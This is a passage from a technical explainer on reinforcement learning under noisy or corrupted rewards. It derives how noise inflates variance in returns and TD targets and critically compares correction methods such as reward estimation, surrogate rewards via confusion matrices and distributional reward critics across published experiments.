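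This evidence doesn't establish where the noise entered in the main runs, because the side experiment was separate and the formula for the noisy reward fits either order. My answer is therefore an inference, though I would be surprised if it were wrong.

If the noise did come after normalisation, the two studies differ in how the noise compares with the reward as training proceeds, as well as in σ. In the second study, σ = 2 was about seven times the size of the average reward of a random HalfCheetah policy, which loses 0.27 per step. PPO went on to earn about 2.5 per step, so the noise became smaller than the reward. Noise added after normalisation doesn't shrink relative to the reward in this way, because the divisor grows as the robot speeds up. With some lag, a steady reward is scaled to about 0.05, so σ = 0.4 stays about eight times as large however well the robot runs.

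Converting to raw units brings the results closer together. For a robot earning 1.39 per step, a typical normalised reward of 0.06 implies a divisor of about 22, so σ = 0.1 corresponds to raw noise of about 2.2 and σ = 0.4 to about 9. The lightest noise in the first study is then comparable to the heaviest in the second. It still did more damage, lowering the HalfCheetah score by 30% instead of 6%, and other differences between the set-ups may account for the rest:

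| | Romoff and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| PPO code | Kostrikov's PyTorch version | Spinning Up, OpenAI's teaching library |
| Reward normalisation | probably, before the noise | none in the library's standard PPO |
| Steps per update | about 2,000 | 4,000 |
| Training length | 1 million steps | 2 million steps |
| Task versions | v2 | v3, except Reacher (v2) |
| Training runs per setting | 10 | 20 |

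Larger batches average out more noise, and longer training gives the agent more data to average over, but neither seems enough to explain the whole conflict. On Walker2d the two set-ups score almost the same without noise (2,341 and 2,223), yet the first falls to 1,412 at σ = 0.1 and the second only to 1,933 at σ = 2. Running the same code with the noise added before the normaliser and then after it would separate the causes.

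### Stating noise size so that it carries across tasks

σ has the units of the reward, so its size means little without a comparison. The simplest comparison is with the standard deviation of the clean rewards, which can be computed from a reward log. Suppose a Breakout agent hits a brick on one step in 50. Its clipped rewards have a standard deviation of √(0.02 × 0.98) = 0.14, so σ = 0.4 is nearly three times as large. On CartPole, every clean reward is +1, so the standard deviation is zero and the ratio is infinite for any positive σ, although the task is still learnable. The ratio also changes with the policy, so it needs a stated reference policy.

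A measure closer to what the agent has to learn is σ/Δ, where Δ is the gap in value between the best action and the next best. Suppose the agent already knows the values of the following states and tries each action n times. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For the gap to be twice that error,

n = 8(σ/Δ)²

In the gridworld examples, a detour lowered the value by about 0.03 on a 10 × 10 board and 0.09 on a 5 × 5 board. At σ = 0.1, the agent needs about 89 tries of each action on the large board and 10 on the small one. However, nobody knows Δ in advance for most tasks. With continuous actions such as motor torques, there is also always another action almost as good as the best.

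For robot tasks it is easier to compare whole episodes. Independent errors over T steps add up to noise of σ√T in the undiscounted return, which can be divided by the gap in clean return between a trained policy and a random one:

σ√T / (J_trained − J_random)

The variances that Romoff and colleagues measured agree with the σ√T rule. At σ = 0.4, the rule predicts an added variance of 160 on HalfCheetah and 8 on Reacher, and the measured increases were about 174 and 8.3.

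The example below applies this measure to the results of Chen and colleagues at σ = 2, using the random-policy scores from Romoff and colleagues.

| | HalfCheetah | Reacher |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per episode | 1,000 | 50 |
| Clean return, trained without noise | 2,621 | −4.9 |
| Clean return, random policy | −272 | −43.1 |
| Gap between them | 2,893 | 38.2 |
| Noise in the return at σ = 2 | 63 | 14 |
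| Noise as a share of the gap | 2% | 37% |
| Clean return, trained at σ = 2 | 2,453 | −10.3 |
| Share of the gap lost | 6% | 14% |

By this measure, the same σ is about 17 times as large on Reacher as on HalfCheetah. The drop in score is also larger on Reacher, but by much less than 17 times, and the drop on HalfCheetah is within the margin of error. The ratio can't predict a score because it leaves out how many episodes the agent sees and how hard it is to work out which actions earned the reward. It is more useful for spotting tests that are not comparable.

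On HalfCheetah, where the two studies conflict, if Romoff and colleagues had added σ = 0.4 to raw rewards, the noise in the return would have been 12.6, less than 1% of the gap between their trained and random policies. PPO would then have collapsed under less than half the relative noise it tolerated in the other study. If they added the noise after normalisation, it would have been about 17% of that gap.

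Different types of noise can go on one scale as well. When rewards are tiny compared with the random draws, uniform replacement adds noise of about √(ω/3). Since it also shrinks the average reward by the factor 1 − ω, it should act like Gaussian noise with

σ = √(ω/3) / (1 − ω)

At ω = 0.1 this is 0.20, and PPO's HalfCheetah score in the first study was 293, against 339 for Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2. At ω = 0.2 it is 0.32, and the score of 55 falls between the Gaussian results of 122 at σ = 0.3 and −131 at σ = 0.4. A 10% corruption rate and Gaussian noise at σ = 0.2 were nearly the same test here, although the settings look unrelated.

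## How reward noise slows learning

Zero-mean noise leaves the best policy unchanged but makes it harder to find. The noisier the values an agent uses to compare actions, the more samples each comparison takes. The number of extra samples depends on both the algorithm and settings such as the learning rate, so one algorithm may rank above another under noise only because its settings were better suited to the noise.

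### Noise in returns and in one-step targets

Suppose each of the T rewards in an episode carries an independent error with standard deviation σ. The noise in the discounted return is then

ε_0 + γ ε_1 + γ² ε_2 + … + γ^(T−1) ε_{T−1}

The variances of independent terms add up, and multiplying a term by γ^t multiplies its variance by γ^(2t). The total variance is a geometric series:

σ² (1 + γ² + γ⁴ + … + γ^(2(T−1))) = σ² (1 − γ^(2T)) / (1 − γ²)

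If independent noise with standard deviation σ is added to each reward, the discounted return at γ = 0.99 has noise with a standard deviation of 5.6σ over 50 steps and 7.0σ over 200. It never exceeds about 7.1σ, because discounting makes later errors negligible. This limit is 2.3σ at γ = 0.9 and 22σ at γ = 0.999.

A method that learns from complete returns therefore trains on values up to seven times as noisy as a single reward. The one-step TD target, r̃ + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state, contains only one reward, which contributes noise of σ. The target also includes the noise in V(s′), which depends on the learning rate α. If s′ is the last state before the episode ends, its estimate is a running average of single rewards. The noise in this average is σ√(α/(2 − α)), or 0.23σ at α = 0.1, which brings the noise in the target to only 1.03σ.

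The other extreme is a state that always leads back to itself, so each update's target includes the error already in the state's estimate. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.1, the noise in the estimate builds up to 2.2σ and the noise in the target to 2.4σ. The target noise is still only a third of the noise in a full return, but it takes longer to average out because successive one-step targets share the error in V(s′), while returns from separate episodes have independent errors.

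### Telling two actions apart

The earlier rule for telling two actions apart, 8(σ/Δ)² tries of each, requires the gap Δ between their values to be two standard errors. At 1.96 standard errors, the usual threshold for statistical significance, the number of tries is

n = 2 (1.96 σ/Δ)²

With Δ = 0.9 and σ = 10, this comes to about 950 tries of each action. An agent that then picks the action with the higher average will be right 97.5% of the time, compared with 74% after 100 tries of each and 58% after 10. If the agent compared full returns at γ = 0.99, the noise in each value would be 71 instead of 10, and the number of tries of each action would rise to about 48,000.

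Small diagnostic tasks are often easy by this measure. *MDP Playground* (Rajan, Borja Diaz and colleagues, 2019) added Gaussian reward noise to tasks with eight states, eight actions and a reward of 1. By the formula, detecting a gap of 1 at σ = 1 takes about eight tries of each action. Two of the eight states end the episode, which leaves 48 combinations of state and action, so DQN's 20,000 training steps allow about 400 tries of each if the agent spreads them evenly. It is unsurprising, then, that the algorithms still made progress at σ = 1 and that their performance fell only gradually as the noise increased.

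Atari games are harder, and noise slows learning more in some games than in others, even though clipping puts their rewards on the same scale. This is probably because Δ differs between games. In experiments by Romoff and colleagues, A2C trained with noise of σ = 0.2 kept 57% of its lead over random play in Space Invaders, 45% in Breakout and only 4% in BeamRider. These percentages are rough because each setting had only three training runs. In Seaquest, for instance, the score was higher at σ = 0.2 than at σ = 0.1.

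### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning's target uses the highest estimate in the next state. The highest of several noisy estimates usually has a positive error, so the target is too high on average even if each estimate is right on average. If all the actions are equally good and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with standard deviation s, the average overestimate is:

| Number of actions | 2 | 4 | 10 | 18 (the full Atari set) |
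|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average overestimate | 0.56s | 1.03s | 1.54s | 1.82s |

The overestimate grows slowly with the number of actions, N. It can't exceed s√(2 ln N), which is 2.4s for 18 actions. *Representative Action Selection for Large Action Space Bandit Families* (2025) proves this general bound.

Here s is the error in the estimate, usually smaller than the noise in a single reward. With σ = 1 and 25 tries of each action, s is 0.2, so the overestimate with four actions is about 0.2. But this overestimate enters the targets for other states. If every state had an overestimate of 0.2 that never shrank, the values would end up too high by 0.2 × γ/(1 − γ), or about 20 at γ = 0.99.

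In practice, the inflation is uneven. The agent has less accurate estimates for actions it has rarely tried, so those are more likely to look better than they are. This can change the ranking of actions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) points out that inflating every value equally would do no harm, because the ranking would stay the same. The paper also shows that errors of any kind cause overestimation, including those of a network that fits its data imperfectly. DQN overestimated values on Atari games that had no added noise, and its scores dropped when extreme overestimates began. Reward noise therefore adds to a bias that DQN already has.

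Van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* introduced the standard remedy. The algorithm keeps two tables of estimates, A and B, and updates one of them at random on each step. To update A, it finds the action with the highest value in A but uses B's value for that action in the target. B's value comes from different steps, so its error is independent of the error that made the action look best in A.

Double Q-learning can make the estimates too low. Suppose two actions have true values of 1 and 0, and every estimate has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary Q-learning uses the higher of the two estimates, which averages 1.20, so it overestimates the better action's value of 1. In double Q-learning, table A picks the action and table B estimates its value. Table A picks the better action 76% of the time, so the double estimate averages 0.76. Van Hasselt proves that, on average,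 the double estimate is never too high and is exactly right when all the actions are equally good. *On the Estimation Bias in Double Q-Learning* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) shows that the underestimation can cause learning to settle on a suboptimal solution.

Double DQN, the neural-network version, replaces the second table with DQN's target network, an older copy of the main network that DQN already keeps. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial fix. One reason to expect this is that both networks learn from the same noisy rewards stored in the buffer, so they share many of their errors. The original method depends on the two tables learning from separate experience.

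### Policy gradients and the critic

REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, runs K episodes with the current policy and then adjusts the probability of each action in proportion to the return that followed it. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, prove that zero-mean reward noise leaves the average update unchanged and adds a variance of at most

σ² H W² / (K (1 − γ)²)

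Here H is the number of steps per episode, and W measures how strongly the action probabilities respond to changes in the policy's parameters. If σ doubles, the agent needs four times as many episodes per update to keep this term the same.

The bound is loose. At γ = 0.99, its factor of 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000. This can be reduced to 1/(1 − γ²), or about 50, because the directions in which different actions change the policy are uncorrelated on average. The same smaller factor applies to the variance of a return.

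Timor and colleagues also ask whether to spend a fixed budget on more accurate rewards or on more episodes. Averaging k readings of every reward divides the noise variance by k, but the budget then covers only 1/k as many episodes, so the noise term above stays the same. More episodes also average out the randomness in the agent's own actions, so running many episodes with noisy rewards is better unless the episodes themselves are expensive. If the reward is biased, though, running more episodes doesn't remove the resulting error.

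Actor-critic methods reduce the noise by replacing part of the return with the critic's estimate. PPO typically does this through generalised advantage estimation, which adds up the TD errors from the current step onwards, each weighted γλ times as much as the one before. The setting λ lies between 0 and 1. By the same geometric series as before, reward noise gives the advantage a standard deviation of

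σ / √(1 − (γλ)²)

| λ, with γ = 0.99 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward noise in the advantage | σ | 2.2σ | 2.9σ | 7.1σ |

A common choice, λ = 0.95, lets in less than half the noise of a full return. A lower λ adds bias because it relies more on the critic, which may be wrong. Heavier reward noise should favour a lower λ, but only up to a point, because the critic also learns from the noisy rewards.

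### Replay buffers and distributions of returns

Having many similar steps in a replay buffer helps average out reward noise, but reusing the same step doesn't, because its stored noise stays the same. If a situation comes up on 1% of steps, a buffer of 10,000 steps holds about 100 readings of it, which can average the noise down to σ/10. A buffer of a million steps holds about 10,000 readings, which can reduce the noise to σ/100, though many of them will come from policies the agent no longer uses.

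Distributional methods learn the whole distribution of returns instead of only the average. Zero-mean noise widens this distribution without changing its average, so these methods treat the noise as part of the return. The sampling problem remains, because the agent still usually chooses the action with the highest average return and has no extra data for estimating that average.

A distributional method can also introduce a bias if it restricts returns to a fixed range. C51, an early version, represents Atari returns by 51 values between −10 and 10. With γ = 0.99 and σ = 2, the noise in a long return has a standard deviation of 14, so C51 would count many returns outside the range as −10 or 10. Rajan and colleagues tested Rainbow, a DQN variant that uses distributional learning among other additions. Its performance, like DQN's, declined gradually as reward noise increased.

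### Learning rate, batch size and training length

The learning rate determines how many past rewards an estimate effectively averages over. With a fixed α, the noise in the estimate is the same as in a plain average of (2 − α)/α rewards, which is 19 rewards at α = 0.1 and 199 at α = 0.01. The lower rate filters out more noise but takes longer to forget its starting point. Suppose the true value is 1, the estimate starts at 0, and each update uses one noisy reward. The typical (root-mean-square) error of the estimate is then:

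| | α = 0.1 | α = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 updates, σ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| 100 updates, σ = 2 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 1,000 updates, σ = 0.5 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| 1,000 updates, σ = 2 | 0.46 | 0.14 |

After 100 updates, the higher learning rate is better at σ = 0.5 and the lower rate at σ = 2. After 1,000 updates, the lower rate is better at both. Both rates were used with the same algorithm. If they had been the default rates of two different algorithms, a short benchmark would suggest that the one with the lower rate was more robust to noise, and a long benchmark would suggest that it was simply better.

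In one published comparison, changing the learning rate reduced the error in Q-learning's value estimates more than switching to Double Q-learning did. In *Factors of Influence of the Overestimation Bias of Q-Learning*, Wagenbach and Sabatelli (2022) used a 3 × 3 grid where every ordinary move earns either −12 or +10 at random, for an average of −1, and the goal earns 5. The correct value of the starting square is 0.36. With a decaying learning rate, ordinary Q-learning overestimated it by 14.4, and Double Q-learning underestimated it by 7.2. With a learning rate fixed at 0.05, ordinary Q-learning was off by 0.1 and collected more reward than Double Q-learning.

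The comparison somewhat favours the fixed rate, because Wagenbach and Sabatelli chose 0.05 after trying several values and do not appear to have tuned Double Q-learning in the same way. The decaying rate probably did so badly because, in a short run, high early rates copy the first noisy rewards into the estimates almost in full, and the rate is too low to correct them by the time better data arrives. The convergence guarantee that Wang and colleagues prove for Q-learning on corrected rewards does require the rate to fall towards zero, though not too quickly, but it applies only to the long run.

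Larger batches also reduce noise, because averaging an update over B independent samples divides its noise by √B. With plain gradient descent and small steps, doubling the batch has about the same effect as halving the learning rate. But when there is little noise to remove, large batches waste samples. *Two Clocks* (2026) measures this in language model training, where each sample is a response that the model writes. Increasing the batch from 512 to 1,536 responses only slightly raised the number of samples needed to make the same progress, but further increases raised it more and more. The batch size at which this waste began fell from about 9,000 responses to about 2,000 as the learning rate rose. Large batches could still end with higher scores, because only the small batch deteriorated or failed late in training.

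Reward noise should raise the batch size at which this waste begins, because averaging helps more when updates are noisier. An algorithm with large default batches may therefore look inefficient on clean rewards and robust on noisy ones. *Two Clocks* was not designed to test this, so it remains a prediction.

Giving every method the same settings removes some of these differences but not all. *Sample-Efficiency of Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (2026) compares types of neural network by training each with PPO at noise levels from 0 to 10. All of them update after every five episodes and train for up to 6,000 episodes, or 1,200 updates. This compares the networks fairly at that batch size, but five episodes may be plenty at σ = 0.25 and far too few at σ = 10, and a network that does badly at σ = 10 might catch up with larger batches.

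Retuning doesn't always help much. *Optimistic Task Inference for Behavior Foundation Models* (2025) studies a pretrained agent that works out from its rewards which task it has been given. On a simulated cheetah, the agent converged more slowly as the Gaussian noise increased. At σ = 10, with clean rewards between −1 and 1, adjusting one of its settings improved performance slightly, but convergence was still slow. At that noise level, the agent mostly needs more data.

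*Rate or Fate?* models language-model training with an answer checker that makes mistakes. For flipped rewards, its key quantity J equals 1 − e₊ − e₋, the factor by which flips shrink the gap between good and bad outcomes. As long as J is positive, training in this model reaches the same end point as with a perfect checker, but more slowly, taking about twice as many steps at J = 0.5. The model follows the average course of training, so it leaves out the extra random variation from sampling. Wang and colleagues account for this variation in an upper bound on the number of samples that a form of Q-learning needs. The bound grows as 1/J², so at J = 0.5 it is four times as large as without flips. Their correction for flipped rewards does not remove this slowdown, because dividing by J restores the gap but enlarges the noise by the same factor.

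If noise mainly slows learning, a score taken at a fixed step partly measures how fast the model learns. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) trained Qwen3 8B, a language model, with different rates of error in its rewards. Late in training, the average score was 0.890 without noise, 0.870 at a noise rate of 0.30 and 0.806 at 0.40. Some runs were still improving after that point, so longer training might have closed part of the gap.

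Training length can also differ between algorithms in the same study. Rajan and colleagues trained the DQN variants for 20,000 steps and the variants of A3C, a close relative of A2C, for 150,000, because A3C took longer to learn. This is reasonable for studying how noise affects each algorithm separately. But A3C had 7.5 times as much data over which to average the noise, enough to make a simple average 2.7 times as precise, so the results can't show which algorithm is less affected by noise.

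## Methods designed for noisy rewards, and the noise each assumes

A lower learning rate or a larger batch averages out noise without modeling it. Other methods try to repair the reward before the agent learns from it, or to limit the harm the noise does. Each depends on the noise leaving some feature of the reward intact, such as its average or its most common value. In the papers that introduced them, these methods were mostly tested on noise that meets this condition.

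### Reward estimation

Romoff and colleagues train an extra network, R̂, to predict the reward from the state, the action and the next state. It minimises the squared error on the noisy rewards,

(r̃ − R̂(s, a, s′))²

The squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the average, so R̂ approaches the expected noisy reward. The agent then learns from this prediction instead of the reward it received. The critic's target becomes R̂(s, a, s′) + γV(s′), and the actor uses the resulting TD error.

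If the agent has seen the same step N times and R̂ is a plain average, the noise variance in the reward falls from σ² to σ²/N. The variance of the whole target falls too, as long as high rewards don't tend to lead to low-value states. A low learning rate also averages rewards, but it slows the critic's learning. The values have to change whenever the policy changes, but the rule that produces the rewards stays the same, so R̂ can average over a long history while the critic keeps learning quickly.

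A small test shows this with an agent that moves from left to right through five states and has no choices to make. The reward is 1, 2 or 5 depending on the state, and the agent receives it with probability one half and otherwise receives zero. Over the first 100 episodes, TD learning with averaged rewards gave more accurate values than ordinary TD learning, even at high learning rates. A reward of 5 that arrives half the time has a standard deviation of 2.5. For a state just before the end with this reward, ordinary TD learning with α = 0.5 keeps a typical error of about 1.4 however long it runs, while an average of 100 rewards is typically off by about 0.25.

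On a simulated robot no step repeats exactly, so the network has to generalise from similar steps, and the 1/N result is only a guide. An untrained predictor also feeds the agent meaningless rewards, and some early runs diverged completely. Romoff and colleagues therefore start with the noisy reward and shift gradually to the prediction over the first fifth of training. Their main results, from 10 runs per setting on the robots and 3 on Atari, include these:

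| Task (algorithm) | Plain, σ = 0 | With R̂, σ = 0 | Plain, σ = 0.4 | With R̂, σ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (PPO) | 1,392 | 1,245 | −131 | 563 |
| Hopper (PPO) | 1,855 | 1,832 | 844 | 1,580 |
| Walker2d (PPO) | 2,341 | 2,456 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Reacher (PPO) | −6.5 | −7.1 | −29.1 | −25.7 |
| Breakout (A2C) | 252 | 271 | 7 | 210 |

Without noise, the method's reported performance is on average 7.6% lower on the robot tasks and 8.7% lower on Atari than the better of two baselines on each task. The baselines are the plain algorithm and a version whose value network also learns to predict rewards. Compared with the plain algorithm alone, the average loss is under 2% in both cases.

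The predictor fails if it lacks an input that the reward depends on. When Romoff and colleagues gave it only the state, PPO scored 174 on HalfCheetah without noise. On Reacher it scored −100, much worse than the −43 of random play. Both tasks penalize effort, and a predictor that isn't given the action can't include that penalty, so the agent probably learned that violent movements carried no penalty.

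The predictor also makes errors, so it helps only if the noise is larger than those errors. In a side experiment on HalfCheetah, its mean squared error stayed at about 0.005 at every noise level. The noisy reward's error was 0.01 at σ = 0.1 and 0.16 at σ = 0.4, so the predictor could remove much more error at the higher level. When the noise replaced 60% of rewards with zero, the noisy reward's error was 0.003, smaller than the prediction's 0.005. That fits the main results for zero replacement, where the average gain on the robot tasks was close to zero at rates of 60% to 80% and became large only at 90% and above.

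### Surrogate rewards

Wang and colleagues replace each observed reward with a different number, chosen so that the average comes out right. Take two reward values, r₊ and r₋, with flip rates e₊ and e₋, and call the replacements r̂₊ and r̂₋. A clean r₊ arrives intact with probability 1 − e₊ and as r₋ with probability e₊. For the average to equal the clean reward in both cases, the replacements must satisfy

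(1 − e₊) r̂₊ + e₊ r̂₋ = r₊

e₋ r̂₊ + (1 − e₋) r̂₋ = r₋

Solving the two equations gives

r̂₊ = [(1 − e₋) r₊ − e₊ r₋] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

r̂₋ = [(1 − e₊) r₋ − e₋ r₊] / (1 − e₊ − e₋)

Suppose the rewards are 1 and 0, with e₊ = 0.2 and e₋ = 0.1. The denominator is 0.7, so the agent receives 0.9/0.7 = 1.286 when it observes a 1 and −0.1/0.7 = −0.143 when it observes a 0. If the clean reward is 1, the agent receives an average of 0.8 × 1.286 − 0.2 × 0.143 = 1. If it is 0, the average is 0.1 × 1.286 − 0.9 × 0.143 = 0.

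The method also works when most rewards are wrong. In CartPole at ω = 0.7, e₊ is 0.7 and e₋ is 0, because a clean −1 never occurs. An observed +1 becomes 5.67, an observed −1 stays at −1, and the average is 0.3 × 5.67 − 0.7 = 1, which is the clean reward.

With more than two reward values, the equations become R = C R̂, where R lists the clean values and C is the confusion matrix. If C has an inverse, the solution is R̂ = C⁻¹R. For continuous rewards, Wang and colleagues divide the range into intervals and treat each as one value.

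In their upper bound, the number of samples grows as 1/det(C)², where det(C) is the determinant of the matrix. With two reward values, the determinant is 1 − e₊ − e₋ and the bound is reasonable, but with many values it can be very loose. For the Pendulum task, where the agent swings a pendulum upright, they divide the rewards into 17 intervals. Under their symmetric noise at ω = 0.3, eight pairs of intervals swap with each other, and each pair contributes a factor of 0.7² − 0.3² = 0.4 to the determinant. The determinant is therefore 0.4⁸, or about 0.0007, which makes the bound over two million times larger than it would be without noise. Yet the correction widens the gap within each pair by a factor of only 1/0.4, or 2.5.

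#### Estimating the confusion matrix

In practice nobody hands the agent the matrix. Wang and colleagues estimate it in four steps:

1. Divide the states into cells (80 for CartPole) and store the noisy rewards for each combination of cell and action.
2. Take the most common reward in each combination as the true one.
3. Count how often each supposedly true value appears as each other value, across all combinations.
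4. Use the resulting frequencies as C, and update them as more rewards arrive.

Using a vote over stored rewards to estimate the clean reward requires the clean reward to be deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same state always gives the same reward. If an action's clean reward is 1 on 80% of tries and 0 on the rest, the vote yields 1, and every 0 is treated as an error. The stored rewards would look identical if the clean reward were always 1 and noise flipped 20% of them.

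The vote also works only if the true value is the most common reading. On CartPole at ω = 0.7, 70% of the readings are −1, so the vote should give −1 and the correction should teach the agent to let the pole fall. But the published scores with an estimated matrix are excellent at this noise level, so the runs probably used other information about the noise.

The table averages the published CartPole scores over the same five algorithms as before. The maximum is 200, and each setting had three runs.

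| Flip rate ω | Noisy reward | Averaging only | Surrogate, known C | Surrogate, estimated C | Estimated C plus averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 162 | 162 | 166 | 168 | 169 |
| 0.3 | 130 | 139 | 152 | 158 | 158 |
| 0.7 | 23 | 26 | 159 | 162 | 166 |

At ω = 0.7, averaging alone is nearly useless, but it helps slightly once the surrogate has corrected the sign of the average reward. Surrogate rewards remove bias but add variance, which averaging then reduces.

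The Atari results are less consistent. With PPO at ω = 0.3 and a known matrix, surrogate rewards raised the score in all five games. In the shooting game Carnival, for example, the score rose from 920 to 4,220. With an estimated matrix, the score in Seaquest fell from 409 to 262. An Atari screen has too many possible states for the vote, so Wang and colleagues treated each batch of 32 neighbouring frames as one state, although the clean reward can easily change within a batch.

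Researchers have since applied the same correction to language models and computer-use agents, where an automatic judge marks each attempt as right or wrong. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) adds it to PPO. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) adds it to GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same question. The corrected version recovered the performance lost to flipped rewards when the flips were artificial and their rates were known.

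*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tested a correction of this type on training data that was half noisy. Even with the true noise rates, the correction did not consistently beat plain GRPO. One possible reason is that it assumes errors are random and independent, while a faulty reference answer causes the same error every time its question comes up.

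### The distributional reward critic

Chen and colleagues also train a network on the state, action and next state, but it predicts which interval the noisy reward will fall into. The method has four steps:

1. Divide the reward range into n intervals of length ℓ, and label each noisy reward with its interval, ỹ.
2. Train the network to output a probability for every interval.
3. Take the most probable interval, ŷ, as the interval of the clean reward.
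4. Move the observed reward by the difference: r̂ = r̃ + (ŷ − ỹ)ℓ.

In the earlier example, with six intervals from 0 to 6, the generalised confusion matrix moved a reward of 2.3 to 4.3, which is in interval 4. If the network gives interval 2 the highest probability for this step, the method subtracts 2 and recovers exactly 2.3, because the noise and the correction both move rewards by whole intervals.

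Gaussian noise can move a reward by any amount, so a correction that moves it by whole intervals usually leaves some error. With intervals of length 1, if noise raises a reward from 2.3 to 3.2, the correction gives 2.2. If noise raises it to 2.7, the reward is still in the right interval, so the error of 0.4 remains. When σ is much larger than an interval and the network picks the right interval, the corrected reward is spread almost evenly across it, with a standard deviation of about 0.29ℓ, where ℓ is the interval length. The correction then removes most of the noise but hides differences between clean rewards in the same interval.

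#### Keeping the intervals in order

An ordinary classifier treats all wrong intervals as equally wrong. Chen and colleagues give more weight to distant ones, with a loss for each step of

(1 + |ŷ − ỹ| / (n − 1)) × (−log p(ỹ))

where p(ỹ) is the probability the network gave to the interval it then observed. With six intervals, an observation four intervals away from the prediction counts 1.8 times as much as one that matches it. This helps with rare rewards, such as the first time a robot runs fast. Averaged over 12 noise settings, HalfCheetah scored 2,127 with this loss and 852 with the ordinary one. On Hopper, where falls end bad episodes early and good rewards are less rare, the scores were 2,678 and 2,199.

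#### Choosing the number of intervals

The number of intervals matters because the correction moves rewards in steps of ℓ. In the example above, four intervals of length 1.5 would turn the observed 4.3 into 2.8 instead of 2.3. Twelve intervals of length 0.5 would recover 2.3, because each step of the noise is exactly two intervals long, but the network would need more data to learn twelve probabilities.

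The basic version, DRC, is given the correct number of intervals and the reward range. The general version, GDRC, estimates both. To choose the number of intervals, it trains several critics with different numbers and compares their losses. With too few intervals, different noisy values fall into the same one and are easier to predict, so the loss rises as the number of intervals grows. The loss levels off once each possible noisy value has its own interval, and GDRC picks the number where this seems to happen. For the range, it uses the 1st and 99th percentiles of the rewards from the last 20 rounds of training. Keeping older rewards reduced its score on HalfCheetah without noise from 2,698 to 1,668, because the poor rewards from early training lowered the top of the range.

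This search has no correct number of intervals to find when the noise is Gaussian. Smaller intervals always split a smooth distribution further, so the loss keeps rising.

#### The 44 of 48 settings

The main experiment covers 48 settings, with 50 runs each, combining four robot tasks with 6, 10 or 16 intervals and ω = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7. A method "wins or ties" in a setting if its return is at least 95% of the best one in the comparison. DRC wins or ties in 44 settings against plain PPO, reward estimation and surrogate rewards with the true matrix. Reward estimation, the best of these baselines, does so in 11. GDRC also wins or ties in 44, but it was compared separately, with only PPO and reward estimation. It lost the other four to reward estimation, three of them at ω = 0.1.

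Both versions assume that the true interval is the most common. With six intervals at ω = 0.7, the true interval keeps 30% of the rewards and the other five share 70%, an average of 14% each. Chen and colleagues note that the shares are less even when there are few intervals, so a wrong interval can come close to 30% or exceed it. The extra weight on distant intervals makes this more likely. At ω = 0.7, DRC scored −3 on HalfCheetah with 6 intervals, 1,373 with 10 and 2,250 with 16.

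### Predicting the variance of the reward

Suzuki and Ogata (2021), in *Stable deep reinforcement learning method by predicting uncertainty in rewards*, leave the reward as it is and change how strongly the critic reacts to it. They add a branch to A3C that takes in features of the screen image and outputs a variance, v(s). The critic then treats each reward as a draw from a Gaussian with mean V(s) and variance v(s), and minimises

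(V(s) − r̃)² / (2v(s)) + ½ log v(s)

Dividing by v(s) weakens the effect of errors in states where rewards are unpredictable. An error in a state with v = 4 moves the estimate a quarter as far as the same error in a state with v = 1. The second term keeps the network from making v very large in every state. The actor also receives the features the new branch learns. The published formula uses the single reward r̃, although A3C's critic normally learns from a return over several steps (five here).

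The method assumes that a large error means noise, but it can also mean that the critic is wrong. If an estimate is off by 10 because the agent has just discovered a better strategy, the best v for that state is about 100, which makes the correction a hundredth as strong as at v = 1.

Suzuki and Ogata tested the method on Breakout, Seaquest and Pong with five runs per setting and noise variances of 0, 0.03 and 0.05 (σ of 0, 0.17 and 0.22). They report learning curves but no table of final returns. In every game, the new version learned faster than A3C without the variance branch and reached about the same maximum score. The difference was largest at a variance of 0.03, and at 0.05 the new version's results also got worse.

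This experiment can't show whether the weighting works as intended. The added noise had the same variance in every state, so it gave no reason to weight some states more than others. If v is the same everywhere, dividing by it has much the same effect as changing the critic's learning rate. The method was also faster without any added noise. Suzuki and Ogata suggest that ordinary Atari rewards already contain uncertainty, but the extra features or a better effective learning rate could explain the result equally well. Adding noise in only some states would distinguish between these explanations.

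*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) uses a similar weighting for language models, where the noise does vary. Its reward model gives each answer a range of plausible scores. The method converts the width of that range into a noise variance and gives less certain answers less weight in GRPO. Because the variance comes from the reward model, errors in the value function can't inflate it.

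### Trimming, shaping and other recent approaches

Trimming, like the truncated mean, is meant for rare but very large errors. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) stores past rewards for each state-action pair and uses a trimmed mean, which limits the influence of the highest and lowest rewards. A trimmed mean can still occasionally fail, and a failure is more likely over a long training run, so the algorithm also applies a threshold to its estimates. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) extends the approach to corrupted states and collects samples in batches.

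Both algorithms require a rough estimate of the fraction of readings that are corrupt, and they can discard a rare genuine reward as an error. If an action gives a reward of 100 on one try in twenty and 0 otherwise, its average is 5, but dropping the top 5% of its rewards leaves an average of 0.

Liu, Summa and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Discriminative Reward Shaping for Reward-Robust Reinforcement Learning*, start from robust training, which looks for the policy with the best return under the worst reward function in some set around the observed one. They point out that many reward functions in such a set differ without ranking any policies differently. For any function Φ of the state, adding

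γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward changes the return of every policy by the same amount, because what one step adds the next step subtracts. Searching through these equivalent rewards is wasted effort. Their method trains a network to find the Φ that makes the remaining reward as small as possible by a chosen measure, subtracts the shaping term, and runs PPO on what is left.

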